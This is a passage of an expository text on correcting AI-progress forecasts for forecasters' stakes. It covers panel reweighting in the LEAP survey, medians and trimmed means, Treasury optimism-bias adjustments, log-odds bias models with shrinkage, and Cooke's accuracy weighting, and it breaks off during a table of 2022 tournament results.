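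Academics who have tried adversarial collaboration in their own fields are a little more positive. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Some had run new studies together, which gives people more reason to change their minds than a debate about the year 2100 does.

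An analyst should therefore use debate mainly to find where forecasters disagree, and not expect it to remove the effect of stakes from an aggregate. In the 2023 project, the two groups differed much more over the speed and consequences of AI progress than over whether powerful AI would arrive this century, so an analyst could ask about each of these separately. Discussion can also spread one person's error to a whole group, which is a good reason to collect independent forecasts first and keep them.

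### A short protocol

The following order suits a panel of 20 or more people and takes each of them perhaps three hours.

1. Write each question with a date, a measurable threshold and a named judge. Ask one enthusiast and one sceptic to say what would count as a "yes", and rewrite the question if their answers differ.
2. Pay a flat fee for taking part. Add a small accuracy prize only for questions that resolve within about two years and would not change what money is worth to the forecasters.
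3. Collect a first forecast privately, under a permanent code. Where a relevant test result is due soon, also ask what the forecast would be after a high score and after a low one.
4. Ask a random half of the panel to list reasons why the event might come earlier than they forecast and reasons why it might come later. Then let everyone revise their forecast.
5. Have everyone rate the same list of arguments, with equal numbers on each side.
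6. Circulate the written reasons without names, making sure that each person reads some from people who disagree with them. Collect a final forecast and keep all the earlier ones.
7. Ask about stakes last, and have someone who has not seen the forecasts fill in the record sheet.

If time is short, the analyst can drop the exchange of reasons in step 6, because it takes the most time and is the least likely to change the aggregate.

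## Reweighting the panel and using medians

Even a careful survey collects answers only from people who choose to reply, and people with some kinds of stake reply more readily than others. Pollsters have the same problem with voters and usually correct for it by raking, which the Forecasting Research Institute also uses for LEAP.

### How raking works

Raking gives each respondent a weight so that the panel matches a chosen population on several traits at once. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, gives an example using sex and education. A pollster first adjusts the weights until 48% of the sample is male, and then until 40% has no more than a high school education. If the second step upsets the balance of men and women, the pollster repeats the adjustments until both traits match the population. Raking requires only the population share for each trait, not for every combination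 of traits.

Murphy and colleagues compared the people who answered LEAP's first wave with its target population, the experts on the original invitation list.

| Group | Target | Respondents | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tied to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Staff of top AI labs | 18% | 8% | 16% |

If a panel needs correcting on only one trait, each person's weight is their group's target share divided by its actual share. That gives 14/28 = 0.5 for people tied to effective altruism and 18/8 = 2.25 for lab staff. With two traits, correcting one group's share changes the other's. Suppose 4 of 100 respondents belong to both groups. Correcting for effective altruism cuts the lab staff's share from 8% to 6.8%, because half of them are weighted down. Raising lab staff to 18% then pushes the effective altruism share back up to 15.9%. Two more adjustments bring both shares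 to within 0.1 points of their targets, giving the following weights.

| Respondent | Number | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism only | 24 | 0.39 | 9% |
| Top lab only | 4 | 3.31 | 13% |
| Both | 4 | 1.19 | 5% |
| Neither | 68 | 1.07 | 73% |

Four people now have 13% of the weight, so one eccentric answer among them matters a lot. The mean of these 100 weighted answers is about as precise as the mean of 76 equally weighted ones.

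LEAP's weights also covered years of experience, age, gender, continent, education and field of expertise. The final shares in the first table differ from their targets by about two points, which can happen if researchers limit extreme weights or stop adjusting early.

### Why the results barely moved

Murphy and colleagues compared the experts' median forecasts with and without weights. In all three waves, the typical difference was zero. The largest difference was 0.38 standard deviations, or about 8 percentage points if forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points.

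If a group makes up a share s of the panel and has a mean forecast of A, while everyone else has a mean of B, the panel's mean is B + s(A − B). Cutting s from 28% to 12% moves the panel's mean by 0.16 times the gap between A and B. If the gap is 20 points, the mean moves by 3.2 points. Moving it by 10 points would take a gap of 62.5 points.

The two corrections in the table may also have offset each other. Doubling the lab staff's share from 8% to 16% moves the mean by 0.08 times the gap between their forecasts and the rest of the panel's. If both groups were 20 points above everyone else, the first correction would lower the mean by 3.2 points and the second would raise it by 1.6. Medians are even less sensitive to reweighting when many people give the same round number. If the median is 20% because a large block of the panel gave that answer, the weights can change a good deal without moving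 it.

The small change shows that the mix of these groups in the panel made little difference, but the groups themselves could still be biased. Raking also assumes that the people who replied resemble the members of their group who did not. An engineer at a top lab who spends 44 minutes on a survey may see AI differently from colleagues who ignored the invitation, and a weight of 2.25 amplifies that engineer's answer whether or not it is typical of the group.

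In ordinary polls, much of the bias can remain after weighting. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* compared answers from over 30,000 interviews with volunteers to 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys. The unweighted answers were off by 8.4 percentage points on average, and the best weighting method reduced this only to about 6. Raising the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews made almost no difference.

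The choice of traits mattered more than the statistical method. Adding political traits such as party and voter registration removed another 1.4 points of bias on average, while more complex methods never improved on raking by more than 0.3 points. The improvement was largest on questions about political engagement, where the unweighted bias was 22.3 points. Weighting on basic demographics removed 2.9 points, and including political traits removed 11.7.

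The same principle should apply to an AI panel, even though it is very different from a sample of volunteers. Weighting on age and continent will probably achieve little unless these traits affect both forecasts and willingness to reply. Effective altruism and lab employment were therefore good choices for LEAP to use. Share ownership would also be useful, but researchers seldom know what fraction of the people they invited own AI shares, so they usually have no target to rake to.

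### A representative panel can still be biased

Raking aims to restore the make-up of the invited population, not to neutralise stakes. In LEAP, it doubled the weight of staff at top AI labs because they had been less willing to reply. This is the right correction for learning what the invited experts think, but someone worried about financial stakes would want to give these staff less weight, since they probably have the most money at stake.

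The invited population also depends on the researchers' choices. Murphy and colleagues looked for prominent experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. Industry made up 36% of the original list and policy 16%, but the researchers weighted the four fields equally. This raised industry from 20% of respondents to 25% of the weight and cut policy from 34% to 25%. They could reasonably have weighted industry at 36% instead. The choice mattered little here because the four fields gave similar forecasts. But if optimists are more likely to enter AI research, raking to a list of AI researchers will reproduce their optimism.

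Murphy and colleagues describe LEAP as "free from the potential distorting effects of financial incentives" that may influence industry leaders' public statements. That description seems too strong, since about a sixth of the weighted panel works for a top lab and may own shares in it.

### Weights chosen for balance

To limit the effect of stakes, an analyst can base the weights on the record sheet instead. The simplest scheme gives each stake group the same total weight.

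Suppose a panel of 100 people estimates how likely AI is to reach some milestone by 2035. Of these, 60 gain if the milestone comes early, 6 gain if it comes late, and 34 have no clear stake and are right on average. The table shows the error in the panel's mean, in percentage points, for different errors in the other two groups.

| Early-stake group | Late-stake group | Ordinary mean | Equal weight for each group |
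|---|---|---|---|
| 10 too high | 10 too low | 5.4 too high | No error |
| 10 too high | 4 too low | 5.8 too high | 2.0 too high |
| No error | 10 too low | 0.6 too low | 3.3 too low |

Equal weights improve the forecast in the first two rows but make it worse in the last row, because the early-stake group was right and lost nearly half its weight.

Balancing the two sides also makes the result noisier, because each of the six people with a late stake counts ten times as much as each of the 60 with an early one. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical random error of the mean rises from 2.0 points to 3.1. An AI panel is likely to have this problem, since only LeCun has a "later" entry on the record sheet, and only for language models.

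Another scheme pairs people who have opposed stakes but similar knowledge. For example, an analyst could match an engineer at an AI company with an equally experienced researcher at a startup that is building a rival to language models. The analyst averages the two forecasts in each pair and then averages the results across pairs. Expertise is then less likely to explain a difference between the paired forecasts, although the engineer may still have seen unreleased models.

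LEAP asked participants to suggest two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which led to 172 more invitations. This is a useful way to find people with opposing views, but they may not have opposing stakes. An analyst should not pair forecasters by their views, because matching every forecast above 50% with one below it would keep the mean fairly close to 50% whatever the evidence.

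### When opposing experts reveal the truth

In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) consider a decision-maker who consults two biased experts in turn. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposed. Even then, the experts reveal the whole truth only if they can answer each other in a longer debate. The intuition is that someone who wants a high number has no reason to correct another person's upward exaggeration, while someone who wants a low number does.

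This result depends on both experts knowing the truth. Valsecchi also describes a 1993 model by David Austen-Smith in which each expert has only partial information, and it makes little difference whether their biases are alike or opposed. AI forecasters are closer to this case, because nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Opposed biases should help more with facts that somebody already knows, such as how an unreleased model performed on a test.

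Experts with the same bias can also be useful if they hold evidence that a listener can check. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) includes a case in which two experts would have the same evidence and can reveal it for free or keep quiet, and each reveals more when the other is present. Suppose two AI companies each independently have a 50% chance of having a test result. If a listener can ask only one and it says nothing, it may well have no result. With two companies, the chance that at least one has the result is 75%, so silence from both is more suspicious.

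Experiments give less reason for optimism about opposing experts. In *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017), participants played advisers who knew a number and a decision-maker who did not. The decision-maker earned most by choosing the number itself, while one adviser gained from a higher choice and the other from a lower one. Decision-makers did no better with two opposed advisers than with one. They tended to follow a lone adviser, whose advice was biased but informative, and often ignored both advisers when two disagreed. Larger biases also led to worse decisions.

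An analyst who always averages would avoid this paralysis, but averaging rewards exaggeration. Suppose the right figure is 50%, one expert wants the analyst to believe 60% and the other wants 40%. If the second expert says 40%, the first must say 80% to bring the average to 60%. The second must then say 0%, and the first goes up to 100%. The average is 50%, which is correct only by luck, because any true figure from 40% to 60% would lead to the same two answers. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, found that competing advisers in their experiment exaggerated, and that they exaggerated more over time.

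When the forecasters are executives and campaigners speaking in public, it is better to have opponents criticise each other's evidence than to average their numbers. Averaging is safer in an anonymous survey.

### Leaving out people with the largest stakes

An exclusion rule might leave out anyone with more than a tenth of their wealth in AI companies. It is easy to explain and apply, but it can discard the panel's best information, as the FDA found when it lost expert advisers.

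*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) gives an extreme example. One expert knows whether an event will happen, and the other knows only that its chance was originally 50%. Averaging their forecasts gives 25% or 75%, with a Brier score of 0.0625. Leaving out the informed expert gives 50%, with a score of 0.25, which is four times as bad.

Insiders at AI companies may be biased, but excluding them can make a panel's forecast either more or less accurate, depending on which way the outsiders are wrong. Suppose insiders make up a fifth of a panel and are 10 points too high, while outsiders are 5 points too low because they have not seen the latest models. The panel's mean is 2 points too low. Without the insiders it would be 5 points too low, even though they were the less accurate group. Excluding them would help only if they were more than 45 points too high.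 But if the outsiders were 5 points too high, the mean would be 6 points too high with the insiders and 5 without them. The analyst usually doesn't know which way the outsiders are wrong.

No rule that uses only the forecasts can solve the problem in general. Arieli and colleagues show that two experts can each hold half of a clue and both say 50%, although together they would know the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, assume that each additional expert adds less new information than the one before. With five experts, averaging their forecasts then guarantees 34% of the improvement that someone with all their evidence could make over a forecast based only on general background information. Trusting one expert at random guarantees 20%, and no method that uses only the forecasts can guarantee more than 36%.

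Both analyses assume that experts are honest and unbiased, so they don't show how to treat stakes, but they suggest keeping the plain average unless the analyst has other information, such as the record of stakes or each person's past accuracy. A cautious analyst can calculate the aggregate with and without the people who have the largest stakes and publish both. If the two differ by only a few points, the exclusion rule matters little.

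### Medians and trimmed means

Medians and trimmed means limit the influence of extreme forecasts without requiring the analyst to know who is biased. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the forecasts from each end and averages the rest. For example, a 20% trimmed mean of ten forecasts drops the two highest and the two lowest.

Suppose ten people would honestly answer 10%, 15%, 20%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 30%, 30%, 35% and 40%. Bias then leads some of those near the middle to answer 95%.

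| Biased forecasters | Mean | 20% trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 32% | 27% | 28% |
| 2 | 39% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 47% | 42% | 33% |
| 4 | 53% | 53% | 38% |
| 5 | 60% | 63% | 68% |
| 6 | 67% | 76% | 95% |

The trimmed mean works with up to two biased forecasters, and the median with up to four. Once half the panel is biased, both do worse than the ordinary mean because they discard or ignore some of the honest low forecasts.

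Neither method offers much protection against modest bias. The experiments on wishful thinking suggest biases of roughly 4 to 10 points, which would leave most forecasts well inside the normal range. In a large panel with a standard deviation of 20 points, if three people in ten lean 10 points high, the mean and the median both rise by about 3 points. Switching to the median limits the influence of an extreme forecast, such as a campaigner's 99%, but does little to reduce a mild bias shared by many forecasters.

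Taking the median instead of the mean also discards more of the information that only one forecaster has. If nine people say 20% and a well-informed insider says 70%, the mean is 25% and the median is still 20%. A trimmed mean would drop the insider's forecast too.

The median can also depend heavily on who is on the panel when forecasters are divided. In the 2023 debate on AI risk, the concerned group finished with a median of 20% for existential catastrophe and the sceptics with 0.12%. If 12 concerned people and 10 sceptics each gave their own group's figure, the panel's median would be 20%. With 10 concerned people and 12 sceptics, it would be 0.12%, while the mean would fall only from 11% to 9%. When a panel is this divided, reporting the two groups separately is more informative than reporting the overall median or mean.

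### Biased majorities and convenient groups

The median doesn't correct for a bias that most of a panel shares, and most members of an AI panel may well share one. If 70% of a panel entered the field because they expected fast progress, the middle forecast will probably come from one of them. One remedy is to take the median of each stake group and then the median of those medians. With three groups, no single group can move the result outside the range between the other two medians, however many members it has.

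The result then depends heavily on how the analyst defines the groups. Suppose company staff and investors each put the chance of some milestone at 50%, safety organisations at 45%, academics at 25% and well-known sceptics at 10%. The analyst could keep all five groups, or combine some of them and average their figures.

| Grouping | Mean of the groups | Median of the groups |
|---|---|---|
| All five separate | 36% | 45% |
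| Staff, investors and safety organisations combined | 28% | 25% |
| Academics and sceptics combined | 41% | 48% |

Staff, investors and safety organisations could be grouped together because they all gain when people expect powerful AI soon, and academics and sceptics because both work mostly outside the companies. An analyst who preferred a low or high number could choose a defensible grouping that produced it, perhaps without noticing. The analyst should therefore define the groups from the record sheet before seeing any forecasts, and ask someone with the opposite view of AI to propose a second grouping. If the two groupings give very different results, the analyst should publish both.

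## Estimating a bias and subtracting it

Besides reweighting forecasts, an analyst can adjust the forecasts themselves by estimating how far a stake has shifted a group's answers and subtracting that amount. The British government has corrected the estimated costs of public projects in a similar way for more than twenty years, so there is some evidence on how well this works.

### The Treasury's percentages

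A council that wants a new tram line has a reason to understate its cost, and its planners may also be too optimistic. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's guide to judging spending proposals, requires officials to raise their first estimates of cost and duration and lower their estimates of benefits. They should base these adjustments on their own organisation's past errors. Officials without such records can use general percentages from an older guide, HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*.

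| Project type | Added to cost, upper | Added to cost, lower | Added to duration, upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 2% | 4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 4% | 39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 3% | 20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6% | 25% |
| Equipment and development | 200% | 10% | 54% |

Officials start from the upper figure, which despite its name is the average overrun of past projects, measured from a middle stage of planning. The lower figure is the target for a project whose managers have dealt with the main risks before signing contracts.

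HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) applies the method to an unusual civil engineering project with an estimated cost of £100 million. Adding 66% for optimism gives £166 million. The planners then spend £10 million to prevent a problem that would have cost £30 million. They raise the basic estimate to £110 million and cut the optimism allowance from £66 million to £36 million, for a total of £146 million. Leaving the allowance at £66 million would count the same risk twice.

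The percentages come from *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002), in which the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald studied 50 large projects from the previous 20 years. According to Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, these projects cost 38% more than expected on average. The 39 that the government bought in the traditional way overran by 47%, while the 11 with private finance overran by only 1%. Park suggests that private investors had little to gain from an optimistic forecast. The difference looks like an effect of stakes, although 11 projects is a small sample and the private contracts also required more careful planning.

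Mott MacDonald had too little data to recommend percentages for benefits or for most running costs. When officials have no other evidence on these, HM Treasury tells them to work out how far the benefits could fall short before the project stopped being worthwhile. Someone correcting AGI forecasts has the same problem, because there are no past arrivals of AGI to compare them with.

### Honest optimism and deliberate understatement

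Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar who built a large database of project overruns, distinguishes two causes of low estimates: optimism bias, which is sincere, and strategic misrepresentation, a form of strategic reporting in which planners knowingly understate costs to win approval. He thought adjusting estimates using past projects would achieve little where planners were mainly misstating costs on purpose. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who first proposed this method with Amos Tversky, told Park that it should work against both causes, because it relies on what similar projects actually cost and largely ignores what the planners say. Kahneman added that an independent body must do the check.

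Park examined 39 large British transport projects that the government approved after adjustments became compulsory in 2003. They overran their budgets by 5% on average, compared with 38% in the Mott MacDonald study. The samples differ, because the Mott MacDonald study included more than transport projects and Park's left out cancelled ones. But a comparison with the United States, which had not adopted the adjustments, also favours them. Britain aimed to finish half its projects within budget and managed 62%, while the United States aimed for 70% and managed 53%.

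Park cites a warning that planners might lower their first estimates once they expect someone to raise them. If planners had lowered them by the full amount of the adjustment, budgets would have been about as inaccurate as before. The 5% average therefore suggests that they did not cancel most of the adjustment, though some may have cancelled part of it. Managers may also have spent the larger budgets because the money was there, which would make the new estimates look more accurate than they were.

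The *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note*, which summarises research for the Department for Transport, similarly reports that rail costs rose by only 7% on average once the estimates included adjustments and contingencies. But the method can fail badly on a single project. A post on an LSE blog reports that the estimate for the main civil construction of HS2, a high-speed railway, rose from £5.8 billion to £10.7 billion by 2020. This increase of about 85% is well above the 66% upper figure. Officials had started from the highest adjustment and reduced it in steps, and each step gave people who wanted the railway another chance to be too optimistic. HM Treasury says someone independent should verify the evidence before officials reduce an adjustment.

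Correcting the average error also leaves individual errors as spread out as before. The 39 British projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. In *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020), the average overrun among 5,303 computing projects was 42%, even without the most extreme tenth, but the median was zero. Adding 42% to every estimate would make most of them too high and leave the worst far too low. A stake effect estimated for a group of AI forecasters could likewise come from a few members, and subtracting it from everyone would make the others less accurate. The *Transport Appraisal Review*, also for the Department for Transport, similarly calls estimates of optimism bias "of little value" unless they distinguish accurately between projects.

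Oxford Global Projects has a stake in this method, since it holds Flyvbjerg's database and advises governments on using it. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and found mixed but mostly favourable results. Some critics argue that overruns often come from complexity and ordinary error, and that estimators can be pessimistic too. One study in the review, of 57 dams and other hydropower projects that the World Bank helped to finance, found that the method would have prevented some loss-making projects but also rejected some worthwhile ones.

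### A model of stake effects

Long-range AI forecasts have no such record of outcomes, so an analyst has to start from the differences between forecasters. A simple model writes each forecast, in log odds, as

forecast = true value + β × stake + personal error

The analyst takes each forecaster's stake from the record sheet, where it is 1 for someone who gains if the event happens, −1 for someone who loses, and 0 for someone with no clear stake. β is the average effect of having a stake. The true value varies between questions but is the same for everyone answering a given question, so it cancels out when the analyst compares people on the same question. If β is 0.5, the correction lowers a 50% forecast from someone who gains to 38%, and a 5% forecast to 3%.

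In the earlier example, company employees put a milestone at 60% (log odds of 0.41) and academics put it at 30% (log odds of −0.85). If the employees have a stake of 1 and the academics 0, the model's estimate of β is 1.25. Subtracting this from the employees' log odds gives 30%, the same as the academics' forecast, so the correction has the same effect as ignoring the employees.

The model has left out what the employees know. With a term for inside knowledge, it becomes

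forecast = value on public evidence + β × stake + γ × inside knowledge + personal error

Here γ is the amount by which inside knowledge should move a forecast. If every employee has both a stake and inside knowledge, and no academic has either, the forecasts determine only the sum of β and γ, which is 1.25. The model fits equally well whether that 1.25 comes entirely from bias, entirely from inside knowledge, or from any mix of the two. Surveying more people or asking more questions would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not help separate β from γ.

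The analyst therefore has to decide what fraction of the gap to attribute to bias. This fraction is the bias share, k, and the correction is k times the gap. If k is 0.5, the analyst subtracts 0.63 from the employees' log odds, and their 60% becomes 44%. Trying several values of k is better than settling on one. The analyst can also use the Treasury's idea of finding the point at which a decision would change. If a government would act on a forecast of 40% or more, the employees' corrected forecast supports action as long as k is below about 0.65.

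The choice of k also affects how to treat the academics. If k is zero, the employees are right and the academics lack information, so averaging the two groups would give too low a figure. Restricting k to between 0 and 1 assumes that the stake and the inside knowledge push the employees' forecasts in the same direction. If they push in opposite directions, the bias is larger than the gap.

People who have inside knowledge but no shares can help narrow the range for k. Suppose government staff who test unreleased models put the milestone at 50%. If they know as much as the employees and have no bias, the remaining gap of 0.41 in log odds between their forecast and the employees' is the employees' bias, and k is about 0.32. But testers may also have a stake, because their work matters more if powerful AI is close.

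As another rough guide, the experiments on wishes suggested shifts of about 4 to 10 percentage points, which near 50% are 0.16 to 0.41 in log odds. For this gap, k would then be between about 0.13 and 0.32.

### What resolved questions add

Once some questions have resolved, the analyst can compare forecasts with outcomes as well as with other forecasts. Suppose shareholders gave each of 26 AI milestones a 65% chance, and 13 of them happened. The log odds are 0.62 at 65% and zero at 50%, so the shareholders overstated the chances by about 0.6 in log odds. With 26 independent questions, the standard error of this estimate, its typical error from chance alone, is about 0.4. Even if 65% had been the right forecast for every milestone, 13 or fewer would have happened about 8% of the time.

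Subtracting the full 0.6 would lower a new forecast of 70% to 56%, a large change to base on 26 questions. Shrinkage reduces an uncertain estimate towards what the analyst believed beforehand, which statisticians call the prior. Suppose the prior for the bias has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. The analyst then expects no bias in either direction on average, but would not be surprised by one of about 7 percentage points near 50%. If the prior and the estimate both follow bell curves, the best correction is

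0.6 × 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.6 × 0.36 ≈ 0.22

This lowers the 70% forecast to about 65%. The table shows how the correction grows if more questions show the same overstatement of 0.6.

| Independent questions | Standard error | Part of the estimate kept | Correction | 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or 7 | 0.8 | 12% | 0.07 | 68% |
| 26 | 0.4 | 36% | 0.22 | 65% |
| 104 | 0.2 | 69% | 0.42 | 61% |
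| 416 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.54 | 58% |

The top row may be the most realistic for AI. AI milestones are so closely linked that 26 questions about one year may contain only as much information as six or seven independent ones.

It helps to compare the shareholders with people who answered the same questions but had no stake, because unexpectedly slow progress would make everyone's forecasts look too high. If the others overstated the chances by 0.4, having a stake would explain at most 0.2 of the shareholders' 0.6, and both groups would share the rest of the error.

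If the others had instead been 0.2 too low, the gap between the groups would have been 0.8. The shareholders' overstatement would make up three-quarters of that gap, so the estimate of k would be 0.75. The analyst could cautiously try this value on questions about 2040. The bias share may be larger for distant questions, where wishful thinking is probably stronger, or smaller if inside knowledge matters more there.

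### Bias, noise and information

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, developed a fuller way of using resolved questions. They analysed a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community to find out why three interventions had each improved accuracy: training people in probability, putting them in teams, and identifying the best forecasters so that they could work together.

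Their model treats each event as the result of many small signals, some favouring the event and some opposing it. The event happens if the total is above zero. A forecaster's information is the part of these signals they pick up. Noise is variation in their forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, and bias is a constant shift in one direction. By comparing forecasts with outcomes over many questions, the researchers estimated information, noise and bias for each group, and calculated how much each contributed to the difference in Brier scores. Lower noise accounted for part of the improvement from all three methods.

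A simple example shows why this division matters when correcting for stakes. Suppose two groups forecast the same questions, and half the events happen.

| | Average forecast when the event happened | Average forecast when it did not | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company employees | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Outside academics | 55% | 45% | 50% |

The employees' overall average is 10 points too high, while the academics' is exactly right, but the employees are much better at telling which events will happen. If everyone in a group gave the group's average, the employees' Brier score would be 0.10 and the academics' 0.20. Subtracting 10 points from the employees' forecasts would improve their score to 0.09. Excluding the employees because of their bias would discard the better forecasts.

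This model doesn't identify the cause of a bias. It would give the same estimate for employees who are too hopeful because of their shares and employees who have misunderstood the technology. To attribute the bias to stakes, the analyst would still need a comparison group without shares.

### How corrections go wrong

A correction can have the wrong sign. In the example with 26 questions, the shrunk estimate of 0.22 has a standard deviation of 0.24, so there is about an 18% chance that the shareholders understate the probabilities. In that case, any reduction makes their forecasts worse. Large accuracy prizes could also make the sign wrong, because a shareholder who is hedging reports too low a probability. If she reports 33% when an unbiased forecast would be 40%, subtracting 0.22 in log odds lowers her forecast to 29%.

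Question wording can also reverse the sign of the bias. Someone who gains from fast progress may overstate the chance that an AI will pass a test by 2028, and so understate the chance that no AI will. The analyst should record which answer the stake favours for each question, or the correction will make some forecasts worse.

Analysts can also correct twice for the same stake. Suppose half of a panel is 10 points too high because of its stake and the other half is right, so the mean is 5 points too high. Halving the weight of the biased group reduces the error to 3.3 points. If the analyst then subtracts the original 5 points, the result is 1.7 points too low. The same can happen when one person has shares, a salary from an AI company and a long public record of early forecasts. Separate studies of these three stakes may have measured much the same bias, and adding their results would then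 count it up to three times. The Treasury reduces its allowance whenever planners deal with a risk directly, and an analyst should likewise subtract less after reweighting a panel or asking forecasters to list the weaknesses in their own case.

Public forecasters may exaggerate more once they expect a discount, as the advisers in the coin-jar experiment did when the researchers disclosed their incentives. Repeating the correction can make this worse. Suppose a group of executives overstates a probability by 0.2 in log odds, and an analyst announces that she will subtract 0.2. If the executives add 0.2 to compensate, next year's data will show an overstatement of 0.4. She then subtracts 0.4, they add more, and eventually their forecasts carry very little information. To avoid this, the analyst can collect the forecasts before announcing the correction, and estimate the bias only from forecasts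 made before people expected a correction. The problem should be much smaller in an anonymous survey.

Estimates borrowed from other fields are risky as well. The Treasury's upper adjustments for cost range from 24% for ordinary buildings to 200% for equipment and development, and Oxford Global Projects found that even British and foreign roads differed enough to need separate cost adjustments. The equipment and development category includes software and "leading edge projects", but applying its 54% increase in duration to AI company leaders' forecasts could easily have made those forecasts worse. It would add about 19 months to a forecast of AGI in three years, and Todd found company leaders only slightly too optimistic.

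The effects measured in forensic psychologists and stock analysts have the same weakness. They are more useful for setting the width of the prior than for choosing the amount to subtract. Someone who thinks those fields resemble AI forecasting only loosely can keep the prior centred on zero and widen its standard deviation from 0.3 to, say, 0.5. The AI results then count for more, so the same overstatement of 0.6 on 26 questions would give a correction of 0.37 and lower the 70% forecast to 62%.

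## Weighting forecasters by past accuracy

An analyst who gives more weight to forecasters with better track records doesn't have to estimate how far a stake shifts people's forecasts, as they would to subtract a bias. The weights depend only on how accurate each forecaster has been, whatever their motives. Someone with shares in an AI company gets less weight only if their forecasts turn out worse than other people's, and an optimistic engineer who knows more than the rest of the panel may get more.

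Accuracy weights can't remove an error that the whole panel shares, since they only shift influence from some forecasters to others. They can also fail to correct for a stake that affects only some questions. An executive has little reason to exaggerate next month's test scores, and could build an excellent record on such questions while exaggerating how soon AGI will arrive, which is what investors care about.

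### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method of this kind is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Risk analysts have used it for subjects such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear accidents. Experts answer the questions the analyst cares about and a set of seed questions, whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The 5th percentile is the figure that the expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below.

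These three figures divide the possible values into four ranges. If an expert's percentiles are right, the true values should fall into the ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p, and call the shares that actually occur over N seed questions s. The distance between the two is

I = sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four ranges

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. The analyst finds it by comparing 2N × I with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means that the expert's percentiles fit the outcomes well, and a score near 0 means that chance is unlikely to explain the poor fit.

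The information score measures how narrow an expert's ranges are compared with an even spread over all plausible values. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, but is zero if calibration is below a cut-off. The following example uses 20 seed questions, a cut-off of 0.05 and invented information scores.

| Expert's estimates | True values in each range, lowest to highest | Calibration | Information | Weight |
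|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but vague | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 0.8 | 52% |
| Somewhat too high | 2, 11, 7, 0 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 30% |
| Far too high | 4, 12, 4, 0 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0% |
| Too confident | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 18% |

The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, while information scores usually differ by much less, so experts gain little by giving narrow ranges that are often wrong. The expert whose forecasts are somewhat too high keeps 30% of the weight, because 20 questions are too few to show clearly that the error is more than bad luck.

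Analysts using Cooke's method usually try different cut-offs and keep the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions, instead of fixing the cut-off at 0.05.

### Does it beat equal weights?

Choosing the weights and the cut-off to suit the seed questions makes the method look good on those questions, so a fair test has to use questions that weren't used to set the weights. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time from a set of earlier studies, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. He found no clear advantage over equal weights. Cooke objected that this procedure is unfair to his method because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the prediction for that same question.

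Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, instead split the seed questions of 33 studies into larger groups. They set the weights on one group and tested them on the other, and repeated this for many splits. Accuracy weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this one-sided would occur about one time in a thousand. Cooke has a stake in his own method, and the test used his own scores, but the result is still good evidence that track records contain useful information.

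The main remaining criticism is that seed questions may not resemble the questions that matter. Seed questions for volcanologists can be about past eruptions, but AGI has not yet arrived, so forecasters can't be tested on earlier cases. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

LEAP will help with forecasts a few years ahead. Its experts give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile for many quantities, which would work in Cooke's formula with four equally likely ranges. But AI outcomes tend to be correlated. If 20 AI questions carry only as much information as 10 independent ones, the calibration score of the expert whose forecasts are far too high rises from 0.01 to 0.12, which would put that expert above the cut-off.

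### Scoring the 2022 tournament

The XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, provides an early test of weighting AI forecasters by past accuracy. Its superforecasters had earned that title mostly by forecasting geopolitics, so an analyst who relied on them was in effect choosing AI forecasters by their accuracy on geopolitical questions.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. Three are scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth is the date when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

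| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
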